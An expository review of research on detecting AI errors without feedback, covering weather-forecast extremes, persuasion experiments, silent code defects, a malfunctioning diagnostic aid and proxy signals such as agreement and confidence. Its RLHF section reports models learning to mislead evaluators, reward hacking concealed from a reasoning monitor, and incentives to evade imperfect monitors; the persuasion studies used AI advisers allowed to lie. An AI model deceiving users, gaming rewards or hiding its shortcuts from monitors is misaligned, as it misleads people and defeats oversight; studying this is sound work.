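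A forecaster who uses an AI model can compare its output with the weather every day, but she will seldom see how it handles extreme weather. Suppose a town has 39 years of temperature records. In a stable climate, each month of the next year has a one in 40 chance of beating the previous high for that calendar month, so the town will break a monthly record about three times in ten years. Global warming makes records more frequent, but after ten years and about 3,650 daily comparisons, the forecaster may still have only a handful of comparisons from record heat.

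Researchers can get around this by pooling weather data from the whole world. In *Physics-based models outperform AI weather forecasts of record-breaking extremes*, Zhang, Fischer and colleagues (2026) collected 162,751 local heat records from 2020 alone, along with tens of thousands of cold and wind records. They compared three AI models with HRES, a leading model that simulates atmospheric physics. Most of the AI models forecast temperature better than HRES overall, but HRES was more accurate on record-breaking events at almost every forecast range. The AI models tended to predict values that were too mild, and their errors grew almost linearly with the margin by which the weather broke the record. Record-breaking weather looks like an ideal example of a failure region, since it is easy to describe and barely affects average accuracy.

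Wessel, Spuler and colleagues (2026), in *Probabilistic AI models outperform numerical weather prediction models*, argue that this comparison was unfair. Each of those AI models gives a single forecast and is trained to predict the average of the possible outcomes, which is seldom extreme, whereas HRES predicts one possible course of the weather, which can be extreme. They instead compared *ensembles*, which are sets of forecasts that represent the range of possible outcomes, for heat over land in 2022. Between 39% and 45% of record temperatures were higher than every forecast in the physics-based ensemble, depending on how far ahead the forecasts were made. For the AI ensembles WeatherNext2 and WeatherGen, the figures were 9–17% and 11–21%.

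A standard statistical correction lowered the physics-based ensemble's figure to 9–16%, so the AI models outperformed only the uncorrected version on this measure. Their probabilities for extreme heat were still more accurate than the corrected version's. Zhang and colleagues had expected AI ensembles to predict records about as poorly as the single-forecast models, because both learn from the same historical data. The 2022 results are evidence against that for heat. The older, single-forecast models are still likely to understate record heat, whether forecasters call this a defect or a consequence of predicting an average. *Can We Trust Evaluations of AI Weather Forecasts for Extremes?* (2026) runs the same tests on three single-forecast AI models and HRES to find out why studies of extremes disagree.

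Users may need to distrust only some of an AI system's outputs. Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?*, tested FGN, the model behind WeatherNext2, on tropical cyclones. FGN forecast a storm's location better than the physics-based ensemble did for about 90% of the 41 storms from 2025 that they could compare. But it tended to underestimate the strongest winds, while the physics-based ensemble stayed closer to the reference data. A forecaster would have good reason to rely on FGN for a storm's path but to consult a second source for the storm's strength.

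These cyclones were severe but not necessarily unprecedented. Climate scientists call an extreme event a *gray swan* if it is physically possible but has not occurred in the available record (*Predicting regional gray swans via translocation*). AI models do not always fail on such events. According to Zhang and colleagues, GraphCast predicted Dubai's unprecedented rainfall in 2024 well, perhaps because the storm resembled earlier ones elsewhere. The models may therefore fail on weather unlike anything in their training data, rather than on any weather that is new to a particular place. The first kind is much harder for a forecaster to recognise.

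Radiologists don't find out whether they were right about many of the women they clear. Meteorologists learn the outcome of almost every forecast but see few extremes in any one place. Pooling cases helps both, but the dispute over record heat shows that experts can disagree about where a system fails even when they have hundreds of thousands of cases with known outcomes.

### Advisers that are always right or always wrong

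*Do People Trust AI Assistants Even When They Are Consistently Wrong?* (Jones, Wong and colleagues, 2026) is the most direct test of whether AI users need feedback. In four experiments, participants answered 30 two-choice questions, mostly on physics and probability, and then discussed five of them with an adviser. During the first four conversations, the adviser argued for the right answer every time, half the time or never. In the fifth, it always disagreed with the participant, and the researchers recorded whether the participant adopted its answer. The AI advisers, OpenAI's GPT-4.5 in the first three experiments and GPT-5 in the fourth, were told to persuade participants and were free to lie.

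The table shows the share of participants who followed an AI adviser in the fifth conversation, grouped by how often the adviser had been right in the first four.

| Experiment | Fifth question | Feedback | Right 100% | Right 50% | Right 0% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | One the participant was unsure about | Yes | 95% | 80% | 61% |
| 2 | One the participant was unsure about | No | 90% | 88% | 89% |
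| 3 | One the participant was surest about and had right | Yes | 67% | – | 21% |
| 3 | One the participant was surest about and had right | No | 38% | – | 48% |
| 4 | One the participant was confident about, rightly or wrongly | Yes | 90% | 55% | – |

In the first experiment, 123 students saw the correct answer after each conversation. They learned to rely less on the adviser that was always wrong, but 61% still followed it on the last question, compared with the roughly 40% who would have switched by chance. By the reasoning that Littlewood and Strigini applied to development methods, an adviser that has been wrong four times out of four has a one in six chance of being right next time. By that standard these students relied on it too much, although they had just heard a new argument.

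The second experiment, with 128 students, was the same except that nobody saw the correct answers. The advisers' records then did not affect whose advice the students followed, even though the students rated the adviser that was always right as making fewer errors than the others.

The third experiment is stronger because it randomly assigned its 420 students to receive feedback or not. With feedback, 67% followed the adviser that had always been right and 21% followed the one that had always been wrong. Without feedback, the figures were 38% and 48%, a difference that could be due to chance. Some students received a one-line hint instead of a conversation. With feedback, 25% of them followed hints from a source that had always been right and 6% followed hints from one that had always been wrong, compared with 19% and 16% without feedback. Conversation made the advice more persuasive overall,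 but students could learn how reliable a source was without a conversation.

The fourth experiment compared AI with human advisers and gave feedback to all 263 people who received advice. Across all five conversations, the AI persuaded people 83% of the time and the humans 65%. A perfect record raised the AI's success rate on the last question from 55% to 90%. The human advisers' rate rose from 45% to 51%, which was not a significant increase. Jones and colleagues suggest that the human advisers may have explained even correct answers badly. The AI also persuaded 83% of those who disagreed with it in the first conversation, before it had any record. Jones and colleagues conclude that people start with high trust in AI advisers and mostly lose it when they see errors.

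That is reassuring about an adviser that is always wrong, but the results for rare failures are less encouraging. On the last question of the third experiment, the adviser always argued for a wrong answer, and the students had been 95% confident of the right one on average. When the adviser with the perfect record made this first mistake, 67% of students who had received feedback gave up a correct answer to follow it, compared with 38% of those who had not. So accurate feedback about a good record made people more vulnerable to the first failure. In the first experiment, where students were unsure of their answers, 96% of those who heard a false claim from the adviser with the perfect record accepted it.

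People also had limited ability to tell true claims from false ones. In the first experiment, advisers succeeded 76% of the time with true claims and 82% with false ones, not a significant difference. Jones and colleagues combined the first and last conversations from all four experiments, excluding those where truth depended on the adviser's record. The AI persuaded people 81% of the time when it was right and 71% when it was wrong. The advantage for true claims was about one percentage point among people who were 50% confident in their original answer, and 17 points among those who were 90% confident. But confidence was a poor guide to accuracy, as Kahneman and Klein would expect, and 45% of the answers people gave with at least 90% confidence were wrong.

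Participants who rated themselves as more expert in a subject answered more of its questions correctly but were no better at resisting the AI's arguments. This fits the idea that knowing a subject and knowing when to distrust an adviser are different skills, but it is weak evidence about real experts, since only 3% of the self-ratings were "advanced".

Even when people resisted a false claim, they did not seem to trust the adviser less afterwards. In the early conversations of the second experiment, the adviser that was always wrong persuaded 53% of those who disagreed with it, compared with 83% for the one that was always right. By the last conversation, both were equally persuasive. Jones and colleagues suggest that people may be sure enough to keep their own answer but not to conclude that the adviser is unreliable. If so, a user could notice several of an AI system's errors and still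 not learn where it fails.

### From overall reliability to failure regions

Jones and colleagues varied how reliable an adviser was overall, so participants didn't have to learn that an adviser was, for example, good at physics but bad at probability. Participants had only five short conversations in one sitting and earned nothing extra for accuracy. The comparisons between feedback and no feedback involved only students at one American university.

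Some features of the design probably made learning look harder than it is in ordinary use. An assistant with no instructions to persuade might express doubt or give up a wrong answer more readily. The researchers also arranged the questions so that an adviser's agreement with the participant gave no clue to the adviser's accuracy. In some earlier studies, people had learned about advisers without feedback, partly from such agreement. Participants also had only five conversations to learn from, far fewer than people who use an assistant for months.

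In other respects the task was unusually easy. The difference between an adviser that is always right and one that is always wrong is the largest possible, and participants in the feedback conditions were told the truth immediately after every conversation. Someone who had five conversations with the system in the thousand-case example would have only a 5% chance of seeing an error and a 23% chance of seeing a case from the failure region.

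Learning where a system fails should therefore usually be harder than learning how reliable it is overall. The user has to divide her evidence among different kinds of case and work out which differences between them matter. Each correct answer on other kinds of case can also raise her trust in the system on the kinds where it fails. Biswas and colleagues found that people carried some of their trust from one task to another. In the third experiment, most students who had talked with an adviser and seen it proved right four times then gave up a correct answer on its advice.

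Local learning could be easier if failures are frequent and the region where they occur is obvious. A user whose system is always right about physics and always wrong about probability could keep relying on it for physics while she learned the difference. With immediate feedback, she might need only a few dozen conversations, since the players in Bansal and colleagues' game learned simple regions in fewer than 150 rounds. Without feedback, the second and third experiments give little reason to expect her to learn the difference at all, unless she already knew enough about probability to be sure that the system was wrong.

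## Errors that look like correct outputs

A user who gets no feedback has to judge an output by what she can see of it, so she will miss a silent error, which shows her no sign that anything is wrong. Someone else might still detect it. For example, a billing program that ignores refunds looks fine to a manager who tries it on ordinary charges, but a programmer who spends ten minutes reading the code may notice the faulty line. Anyone who enters a charge and an equal refund will see that the balance is not zero, although it should be.

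Whether an error is silent therefore depends on who is checking, what evidence she has and how much time she takes. Let *s* stand for everything she observes with that evidence and time. Errors are completely silent to her if every possible *s* is as likely when the output is wrong as when it is right.

Errors that look like correct outputs can be common. A system can be wrong on half its outputs without any visible sign. Later events expose some of these errors, but a user learns nothing from the ones that stay hidden.

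### Why reading more outputs does not help

The argument that nobody can learn to catch silent errors by reading has three premises:

1. A reviewer can treat wrong outputs differently from right ones only if something she observes tends to differ between them.
2. When errors are silent, nothing she observes differs in this way.
3. No later event shows her which outputs were wrong.

The first two premises already imply that she can't pick out the errors. If *b* is the base rate of failure, Bayes' rule gives the chance that an output is wrong once she has observed *s*:

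P(wrong | *s*) = *b* P(*s* | wrong) / [*b* P(*s* | wrong) + (1 − *b*) P(*s* | right)]

Because the errors are silent, P(*s* | wrong) equals P(*s* | right), and the formula reduces to *b*. Whatever rule she applies to her observations, the outputs she flags will be wrong as often as the ones she accepts. If she flags 100 of the thousand cases, she can expect to catch one of the ten errors, as she would by picking 100 at random. Neither years of practice nor knowing the system's exact error rate would change this.

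The third premise implies that she can't learn the error rate either, so she is in the same hopeless game as the reviewer who can only accept or take a precaution.

Most real errors leave some sign, but a weak sign is of little use when errors are rare. At a base rate of 1%, a sign must be about 5.2 times as common among wrong outputs as among right ones to raise the chance of error to 5%, where a full check becomes worthwhile. If a reviewer correctly notices that wrong answers are twice as likely to contain a certain phrase, the chance of error in answers with that phrase is still only about 2%, too low to justify checking them.

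A similar limit applies to any combination of signs. Suppose that any set of observations is at most five percentage points more likely for wrong outputs than for right ones. Then a rule that flags 3.4% of right outputs catches at most 8.4% of wrong ones. The reviewer with a sensitivity of 2 caught 57% of wrong outputs at the same false-alarm rate.

### Evidence from outside the output

The second premise needs scrutiny because a reviewer usually sees the case as well as the output. Suppose that reading the outputs reveals none of the ten errors in the thousand-case example. An output from the failure region still has a 15% chance of being wrong. A reviewer who knows the region can halve her losses by checking its 50 cases, even if she notices nothing odd about the outputs. She can't tell which of the 50 are wrong before she checks them, so she has to distrust every output from the region.

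She could not have discovered that region by reading, however. Somebody had to find out which outputs were wrong, for instance by testing the system on cases with known answers. *When Passing Tests Hides Vulnerabilities* (2026) examines 1,030 runs in which AI agents repaired code and identifies 170 confirmed silent failures, which tests and review by language models were not enough to detect. The failures followed recurring patterns in the type of vulnerability and its location in the code, which suggests that a reviewer could recognise failure regions from the task. But a pattern among failures marks a failure region only if it is less common among the successes, since a type of vulnerability could account for many failures because many tasks involved it.

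A reviewer can also change what she observes by running a different test. The program's answers to ordinary charges do not reveal the refund error, but its answer to one well-chosen input makes the error obvious. A computer can even check a formal proof for a person who could not follow it. So the argument shows only that a particular way of checking cannot reveal an error. How much the argument matters in practice depends on whether people know which test to run.

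### Programmers and silent defects

Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026), in *Looks Fine to Me*, studied such errors with 36 programmers who used an AI coding agent. Each programmer completed two rounds of three short Python tasks, and the agent wrote one function per task. In each round, one function was correct, one had a silent defect and one had a visible defect. The programmers had to get each function through automatic checks before handing it over, and they knew these checks covered only basic functionality. The correct function and the silently defective one passed. The visibly defective one failed, and a comment pointed out the problem.

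Passing the checks therefore ruled out the visible defect but did not distinguish between the other two functions. Half of the functions that passed at first were wrong. Participants had no obvious way of knowing this, but they could have tested the requirements that the checks left out. For each silent defect, the table shows a test that would have exposed it and how many participants resolved it.

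| Purpose of the function | Silent defect | Test that exposes it | Resolved |
|---|---|---|---|
| Merge overlapping class times | Also merges back-to-back classes | Two classes that share a boundary | 1 of 12 |
| List who attended each class | Lists each member in only one class | One member in two classes | 3 of 12 |
| Report each machine's status | Keeps the first reading, not the latest | Two readings in the wrong order | 4 of 12 |
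| Order a waiting list | Keeps a member's first listed request, not the earliest | An earlier request listed later | 5 of 11 |
| Merge duplicate tags | Separates "HIIT" and "hiit" again when sorting | One tag in capitals and lower case | 6 of 12 |
| Total each member's bill | Ignores refunds | A charge and an equal refund | 9 of 12 |

Participants resolved 27.8% of the silent defects in the first round and 51.4% in the second. In 65 of the 71 silent-defect tasks with a recorded outcome, they did more than rely on the automatic checks, but often they added only a *generic* check, such as rerunning the supplied example or asking the agent to review its work. A *diagnostic* check has a result that depends on whether the defect is present. Even a check aimed at a real requirement may not be diagnostic. For example, testing the billing function with a cancelled charge would not have revealed the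 defect, because the function handled cancellations correctly.

Participants examined a task-specific risk in 40 tasks, and in 35 of these they produced evidence that could expose the defect. They recognised the defect in 30 of the 35 but did not see what the evidence meant in the other five. They fixed 26 of the defects they recognised, and two more in other ways. Most of the defects they failed to resolve (29 of 43) were in tasks where they had used only required or generic checks and had not examined a task-specific risk.

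Participants' confidence was almost no help in identifying unresolved defects. In 34 of those 43 tasks, they rated their confidence that the function met all the requirements at 4 or 5 out of 5. Average confidence was only slightly lower for unresolved defects than for resolved ones, and it was no more informative in the second round. Participants' ratings of how thoroughly they had checked were more informative, but only when compared with their own usual ratings. The sixteen people who resolved one silent defect and missed the other rated themselves, on average, 0.93 points more thorough on the task they got right.

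Participants spent 10.8 minutes on the tasks where they resolved the defect and 5.8 minutes on those where they didn't. Some of the difference may be time spent fixing the defect after finding it, so these figures don't show that a reviewer who spends twice as long will catch more. Participants also spent a larger share of their time not typing on the resolved tasks, possibly because they were reading and thinking. A reviewer who looks less busy could therefore be reviewing more carefully.

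Programming skill helped users resolve silent defects. Beginners resolved 17%, intermediate programmers 39% and advanced programmers 57%, although there were only six beginners and seven advanced programmers. Experience with AI agents made no detectable difference. Programmers know what tends to go wrong at the boundary between two time slots, so they can think of a test for it. Frequent use of an agent teaches this only if users find out when the agent was wrong, and they usually don't find out about silent defects.

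The improvement in the second round shows that people can get better at catching silent errors once someone exposes them. Between rounds, participants saw how their first three solutions had done. In the second round, they ran extra checks as often as before but recognised 54% of the silent defects, up from 31%. One participant, surprised to have failed a task, began to suspect a trap and checked more thoroughly. There was no comparison group without results, so practice could explain some of the gain. Suspecting a trap was also reasonable in an experiment where one function in three had a silent defect, but at an error rate of 1% the same suspicion would lead to many fruitless checks.

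A visible failure may also have made people briefly more careful. Participants resolved 12 of 24 silent defects when the preceding task had a visible defect, but only 1 of 11 when a correct task came between the visible defect and the silent one. The second figure comes from only six people, and Dissanayake and colleagues treat the result as suggestive. It fits the older finding that people monitor automation less closely after it has worked well for a while.

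### Physicians and a failing heart-sound system

A physician who listens to a recorded heartbeat has fewer ways to produce new evidence than a programmer, who can rerun a function on any input, but she can compare the AI system's answer with her own. Schlicker, Tepohl and colleagues (2026), in *Challenges for human oversight in detecting system malfunctions in AI-assisted medical diagnostics*, tested whether that comparison is enough to reveal that the system is failing.

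They describe the 48 participants in their randomised trial as physicians, though 37.5% were final-year medical students. Each participant classified 40 heart recordings as normal or abnormal with advice from an AI system. Participants had read beforehand that the system was 96% accurate in validation. The researchers had written the advice themselves, and it was right in 90% of the first ten cases, 60% of the next ten, 50% of the third ten and none of the last ten. For the last ten, they also paired each sound with the visual display of a different recording, as an extra clue that something was wrong.

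Participants classified 81% of recordings correctly in the first block and 58% in the last. They would have done better in the first block by always accepting the advice. In the last block, where the advice was always wrong, they accepted it 42% of the time. When asked afterwards about the experiment, only 12.5% mentioned that the system had become less reliable. When asked directly whether the system had changed, 37.5% reported this.

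Half the participants had to classify each recording before they saw the advice and could then revise their answer. This is a form of *cognitive forcing*, which makes people think a case through for themselves. It did not help overall, and in the last block this group did worse than the group that saw the advice first (52% correct compared with 65%). Their unassisted answers had not become significantly less accurate over the four blocks, so the mismatched displays are unlikely to explain their poor final answers. Since the advice in that block was always wrong, they must have lost accuracy by giving up correct answers, as students did in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues.

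These errors were not strictly silent, because participants could often hear the right answer and so had some evidence that the advice was wrong. For example, a physician who is right 80% of the time, and whose errors are independent of the system's, would disagree with the advice on about 2.6 of the first ten recordings, 4.4 of the second ten, 5 of the third and 8 of the fourth. If the system were 96% accurate, she would expect to disagree on about 2.2 in each block of ten, and the chance of eight or more disagreements in a block would be less than 1 in 5,000.

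Yet the same physician would have good reason to side with the system at first, because if it were 96% accurate, it would be right in 86% of their disagreements. To detect the malfunction, she has to keep count of the disagreements and at some point stop treating them as her own mistakes. The participants who answered before seeing the advice seem to have had trouble with this. Their confidence in their initial answers fell before their trust in the system did, although those answers were no less accurate. Schlicker and colleagues tentatively suggest that the advertised accuracy led people to question their own judgment instead of the AI.

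The trial compressed a decline into 40 cases and always presented it in the same order. A real fault might be smaller, or come and go, and would then be much harder to detect from disagreements. On the other hand, half of the participants had no independent answer to compare with the advice, and none had a running tally of disagreements. A hospital's software could easily keep such a tally, which would show that the physician and the system had begun to differ, but not which of them was at fault.

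Asking physicians to judge the system's reliability case by case may not help either, because it gives them no new evidence about that reliability. In *Facilitating Trust Calibration in Artificial Intelligence–Driven Diagnostic Decision Support Systems*, a small study at a Japanese university, ten physicians judged whether an AI system's diagnoses were reliable, and their judgments were right 61.5% of the time. Their own diagnoses were correct in 41.5% of cases, compared with 46% for ten physicians in a control group, a difference that could easily be due to chance.

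### Training that removes the signs of error

Developers train many AI systems on judgments of their outputs, and this can change what errors look like. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback* (RLHF), people rate a language model's answers, and a second model, called the reward model, learns to predict the ratings. Developers then train the language model to produce answers that the reward model scores highly. This kind of training can directly discourage only the errors that raters can see.

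A model might get 20 of 100 answers wrong, with flaws that a rater can see in 15 of them. Training against visible flaws might correct those 15 answers, which would cut the error rate to 5%, or it might remove the flaws but leave the answers wrong, which would keep the error rate at 20%. The rater would record the same improvement in both cases because she would no longer see any flaws.

In *Reward Optimization Favors Undetected Violations and Motivated Reasoning*, Baum (2026) makes a similar argument about AI agents that are rewarded for completing a mission and penalized when an imperfect monitor catches them breaking a safety rule. In the simplest version, an agent gains *g* by breaking the rule, and the monitor catches it with probability *q* and imposes a penalty *L*. Breaking the rule earns more on average whenever *g* > *qL*. If the penalty is ten times the gain, this holds whenever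 the monitor catches fewer than one violation in ten. Further training can then make the agent better at evading the monitor, which lowers *q* and makes violations more rewarding still. This analysis of incentives doesn't show how often real training has that effect.

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) tested how RLHF affects people's judgments of a model's work. Evaluators had three minutes to judge the model's answer to a question about a long passage, or ten minutes to judge a program it had written. After RLHF, they approved more of the model's work, though it was hardly more accurate. On questions the model got wrong both before and after training, the share of wrong answers they approved rose from 41% to 65%. The share rose from 47% to 70% with a second reward model, and from 30% to 48% for programs.

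The researchers' examples show which signs of error disappeared after training. Before training, the model sometimes began by defending one answer and ended by defending the other, which evaluators noticed. Afterwards, its arguments for wrong answers were more consistent, and the evidence it invented was more convincing. Its wrong programs had often failed the first test an evaluator wrote, but after training they could pass all three to five of the evaluator's tests, and they were harder to read. Experience in looking for contradictions and obvious bugs would have helped an evaluator less with the new version, even if it was wrong just as often.

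These errors were hard to see partly because people had only three minutes to check them. The passages averaged about 5,000 tokens, or very roughly 3,700 words, which is too long to read carefully in that time. The correct answers came from people without a time limit, so some people could detect these errors. Wen and colleagues also tried a detector that uses a model's internal activity. It had worked almost perfectly on a model deliberately trained to write flawed code, but here it did little better than guessing.

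Chandna, Fluri and Carroll, in *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?*, later found serious problems in the study's code. The reward models saw the question, the two possible answers and the argument, but not the passage. Without the passage, a wrong answer with a good argument looks like a right one with a good argument, so the unlearnability argument applies to the reward models as well as to people. The language model saw passages cut so short that about 86–88% of the questions could not be answered from the text. This gave it little opportunity to learn to answer correctly, though it could still learn to sound correct.

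When Chandna and colleagues supplied the full passages, switched to a newer model and made some smaller changes, training raised accuracy from 49% to 72%. When they cut the passages again but kept the newer model, accuracy hardly improved, but it no longer fell as the reward rose. The missing text therefore can't be the whole explanation for the original result. They reran only one of the three settings and did not repeat the human evaluations. About a third of the programming prompts had also been cut short, but they did not test how much that mattered.

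The 2024 figures are therefore a poor guide to how much ordinary training leads models to mislead people. They are better evidence of what happens when neither a model nor its grader has the information to tell correct answers from incorrect ones. This could happen without a bug if a model worked on problems that its graders didn't understand. Chandna and colleagues do not dispute that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. *CoT Monitoring*, a paper from OpenAI, reports anecdotally that agents found more complex exploits that were harder to detect as training continued.

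Google reported a more recent case in October 2026. Dragan and Popa (2026) introduced the company's approach to the safety of its new model in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*. The case comes from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, and concerns *reward hacking*, in which a model earns a high score through a shortcut instead of doing the task as intended. In a small training run that was not part of any released model, training had put pressure on the model's written reasoning, where the model often mentioned such shortcuts.

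Over the run, words associated with reward hacking became 61% less frequent in the model's reasoning, while features associated with it became 26% more common in the model's solutions. The share of shortcuts that the model didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. If the solution features are a fair measure of how many shortcuts the model took, the number of unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled.

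In a comparable run where the training process had no access to the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the pressure on the reasoning caused the model to stop mentioning them, although the comparison involves only two runs. Google could still detect the shortcuts in the solutions, but a monitor that tracked only the wording of the reasoning would have recorded a large improvement while the behaviour was getting worse.

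## Agreement, confidence and other substitutes for the truth

Mentions of shortcuts in a model's written reasoning are a *proxy signal*, something observable that people use in place of ground truth. Users who get no feedback have other proxy signals, such as whether the system agrees with them, how confident it sounds and whether a second system gives the same answer. How much these signals reveal depends on whether the user and the system, or the two systems, tend to make the same mistakes, which is harder to observe.

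### Trusting a system that agrees

*Human Reliance on Machine Learning Models When Performance Feedback is Limited* (Lu and Yin, 2021) tested whether people judge a model by how often it agrees with them. Participants read about two people who had met at a speed-dating event, then predicted whether one wanted to see the other again. After seeing a model's prediction, they could change their answer.

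The first experiment had 301 participants and began with 20 cases on which people in a pilot study had felt confident. The majority's answer in the pilot was right on 14 of these cases and wrong on six. Each participant worked with one of three models, chosen at random. All three models were right on 14 of the 20 cases, but one matched the majority's answer on 40% of the cases, another on 70% and the third on 100%. Participants never learned whether any answer was right. They then saw ten more cases on which people tended to be unsure and all three models made identical predictions.

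On these ten cases, participants who had worked with the most agreeable model adopted its answer more often than those who had worked with the least agreeable one. When participants had initially disagreed with the model, the two groups differed by about half a standard deviation in how often they switched to its answer. Agreement increased reliance whether the model was right or wrong. Participants had carried their trust from cases where they felt sure to cases where they did not.

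Yet the most agreeable model was wrong on exactly the six cases that the majority got wrong. The least agreeable model was the only one that got all six right, so it alone could have corrected all the majority's mistakes, but participants relied on it least.

In the second experiment, 466 people learned the model's overall accuracy on the first 20 cases, which was either 50% or 80%. They then relied on the model more when its accuracy was higher, and how often it had agreed with them earlier had no significant effect. Knowing the overall accuracy protects people from trusting a model merely because it shares their mistakes. But a user who considers only overall accuracy may miss a kind of case on which she and the model often disagree.

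The third experiment was meant to keep agreement constant and vary how confident people felt when they agreed or disagreed with the model. People relied on the model less after disagreeing with it on cases they felt confident about, but only if they had also felt confident about the cases where they agreed. Lu and Yin suggest that people who mostly agree with a model while unsure of themselves may not be alarmed enough when it contradicts something they feel sure about. The evidence from this experiment is weaker because agreement was not quite constant, so they analysed only the 308 of 402 participants who had agreed with the model on at most eight of 12 cases. That selection partly undoes the random assignment.

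A later test found that agreement had a much weaker effect on reliance. In *Homophily and Incentive Effects in Use of Algorithms*, Fogliato, Fazelpour and colleagues (2022) asked 493 people to predict whether criminal defendants would be rearrested within three years. The researchers switched between two equally accurate models so that the advice matched a participant's own answer on nine, five or one of ten hard cases. The number of matches had no clear effect on how much participants relied on the advice in 15 later cases. Without feedback, participants with five matches switched to the model's answer somewhat more often than those with one, but nine matches did not increase reliance further.

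The two results are compatible, because Lu and Yin varied agreement on cases where people felt confident, while Fogliato and colleagues varied it on cases where people did not. Participants in the second study were right on only 45% of the hard cases, so they had little reason to judge the model by its agreement with them. Agreement made them more confident in their own predictions, but only when they received no feedback. The researchers had arranged the agreement, so this confidence had no basis, though participants couldn't have known that.

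People may also check an AI system's reasoning less when they agree with its conclusion, according to earlier evidence cited in *Right Advice, Wrong Reasons* (2026).

### What agreement reveals

Suppose that a question has two possible answers, that the AI is right with probability *a* and the reviewer with probability *h*, and that their errors are independent. They agree when both are right or both are wrong, so

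agreement rate = *ah* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *h*)

If the AI's accuracy falls by one percentage point, its agreement with a reviewer who is right with probability *h* falls by 2*h* − 1 points. The drop is 0.8 points if the reviewer is right 90% of the time, 0.2 points if 60% and zero if 50%.

The table compares the system's two accuracies from the thousand-case example, 99% overall and 85% in its failure region. The last column gives roughly how many cases a reviewer needs to tell them apart, with at most a 5% chance of mistaking either for the other.

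| Reviewer's accuracy | Agreement if the AI is 99% accurate | Agreement if the AI is 85% accurate | Cases needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 99% | 85% | 30 |
| 90% | 89.2% | 78% | 115 |
| 60% | 59.8% | 57% | 3,400 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | No number is enough |

Since only one case in 20 comes from the region, a reviewer with 90% accuracy would have to review about 2,300 cases before agreement revealed the problem there. At 60% accuracy, she would need about 68,000. The last row also applies to the early conversations in the persuasion experiments by Jones and colleagues, who chose the questions so that each participant had answered half of them correctly.

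Agreement is more informative when a question has many possible answers, because two independent mistakes then rarely match. On such questions, even a reviewer who is right only half the time would agree more often with the 99% accurate system (about 49.5% of the time) than with the 85% accurate one (about 42.5%).

These calculations assume that the reviewer knows her own accuracy. Her accuracy and the AI's enter the formula in the same way, so a drop in agreement could come from either. If the AI stayed 99% accurate and her own accuracy fell from 90% to 80% on some kind of case, agreement would fall from 89% to 79%. She would see nearly the same drop in the AI's failure region.

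Limiting the comparison to cases where a person feels confident helps only if she is more accurate on those cases. In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the majority was right on just 70% of the confident cases, but the researchers had selected those cases partly to include mistakes.

Agreement can also help a reviewer decide whether to check a single output. Inside the failure region, an output has a 15% chance of being wrong. If a reviewer with 90% accuracy independently reaches the same answer, that chance falls to 1.9%. If she reaches the other answer, it rises to 61%. If checking is worthwhile only when the chance of error is above 5%, she should check only the outputs she disagrees with, about 22% of those in the region. For a reviewer with 60% accuracy, the chance of error is 10.5% when she agrees and 21% when she disagrees, so she should still check every output in the region.

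### When the reviewer and the AI share mistakes

*Correlated errors* are errors that two judges tend to make on the same cases. If *c* is the share of cases on which both are wrong, the agreement rate on a two-option question is

agreement rate = *a* + *h* − 1 + 2*c*

In Lu and Yin's first experiment, the models and the majority were all 70% accurate, so their agreement rate was 40% plus 2*c*. The three models made none, half or all of the majority's six mistakes, which gives agreement rates of 40%, 70% and 100%. These rates therefore differed only because the models shared different numbers of mistakes with the majority.

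Shared mistakes can also make a worse system look better. Take the reviewer with 90% accuracy and the system with 85%. If their errors are independent, they agree on 78% of cases. If the system makes every mistake she makes, plus some of its own, they agree on 95%. That is more than the 89.2% of cases on which she would agree with a 99% accurate system whose errors were independent of hers. Sharing her mistakes also raises the 85% accurate system's error rate on the outputs she agrees with from 1.9% to 10.5%, so she would skip checks that were worth making.

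A reviewer and a system can make the same mistakes for several reasons. They may have learned from the same textbook, or the same blurred scan may mislead them both. The reviewer may also see the system's answer before forming her own, and then her agreement is hardly independent evidence.

### Learning what an AI's confidence means

Some systems attach a confidence level to each answer, which could help a user find the doubtful ones. These levels are often too high or too low, but the user could learn to correct for that. In *Learning to Trust*, Li and Steyvers (2026) tested whether people can learn to do this when they get immediate feedback.

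The study's 200 participants watched a one-second animation of coloured dots, then saw an AI's answer about which colour had the most dots and how confident it was. They judged whether the AI was right and were immediately told if they were correct. The colours had equal numbers of dots, so participants could succeed only by learning how the AI's confidence related to whether it was right. Over 50 trials, the AI was right half the time, and its confidence followed one of four patterns. The table gives the share of correct judgments in the first and last ten trials.

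| The AI's stated confidence | First ten trials | Last ten trials |
|---|---|---|
| Standard | 62% | 86% |
| Too high | 55% | 87% |
| Too low | 62% | 88% |
| Reversed (higher when wrong) | 42% | 69% |

People coped well with confidence that was too high or too low. The reversed pattern was much harder: 44% of participants in that group failed to learn, compared with fewer than 15% in each of the other groups. The researchers counted participants as having learned if they got more than 60% of the last 20 trials correct.

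Li and Steyvers describe the learning with a simple model. If *c* is the AI's stated confidence and *v* is the accuracy a person expects at that level, then

log[*v*/(1 − *v*)] = *b* + *w* log[*c*/(1 − *c*)]

Here *b* is the person's baseline trust and *w* is how strongly she responds to the stated confidence. After each trial, both change in proportion to the gap between *v* and the outcome (1 if the AI was right, 0 if it was wrong). Participants initially expected the AI to be right about 65% of the time when it stated 50% confidence. By the end, those whose AI was overconfident put that figure at only about 13%. In the reversed condition, people who failed to learn ended with *w* near zero, so they were ignoring the stated confidence instead of inverting it.

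The task made learning easy. An ideal observer could have correctly judged 97% of the answers from the stated confidence alone, and participants saw about 25 wrong answers each. At an error rate of 1%, a user would need about 2,500 outputs to see that many wrong answers.

Other evidence suggests that people often leave their beliefs unchanged after feedback. In *The Belief Update Gate*, Biswas, Erlei and Gadiraju (2026) reanalysed their experiment with the assistant that did grammar, travel planning and picture questions. After learning whether the assistant had been right, participants left their estimate of its accuracy unchanged in 67% of trials. When they did revise it, the change was about the size given by Bayes' rule. The average revision, which was half that size, therefore combines trials with no change and trials with a roughly Bayesian one.

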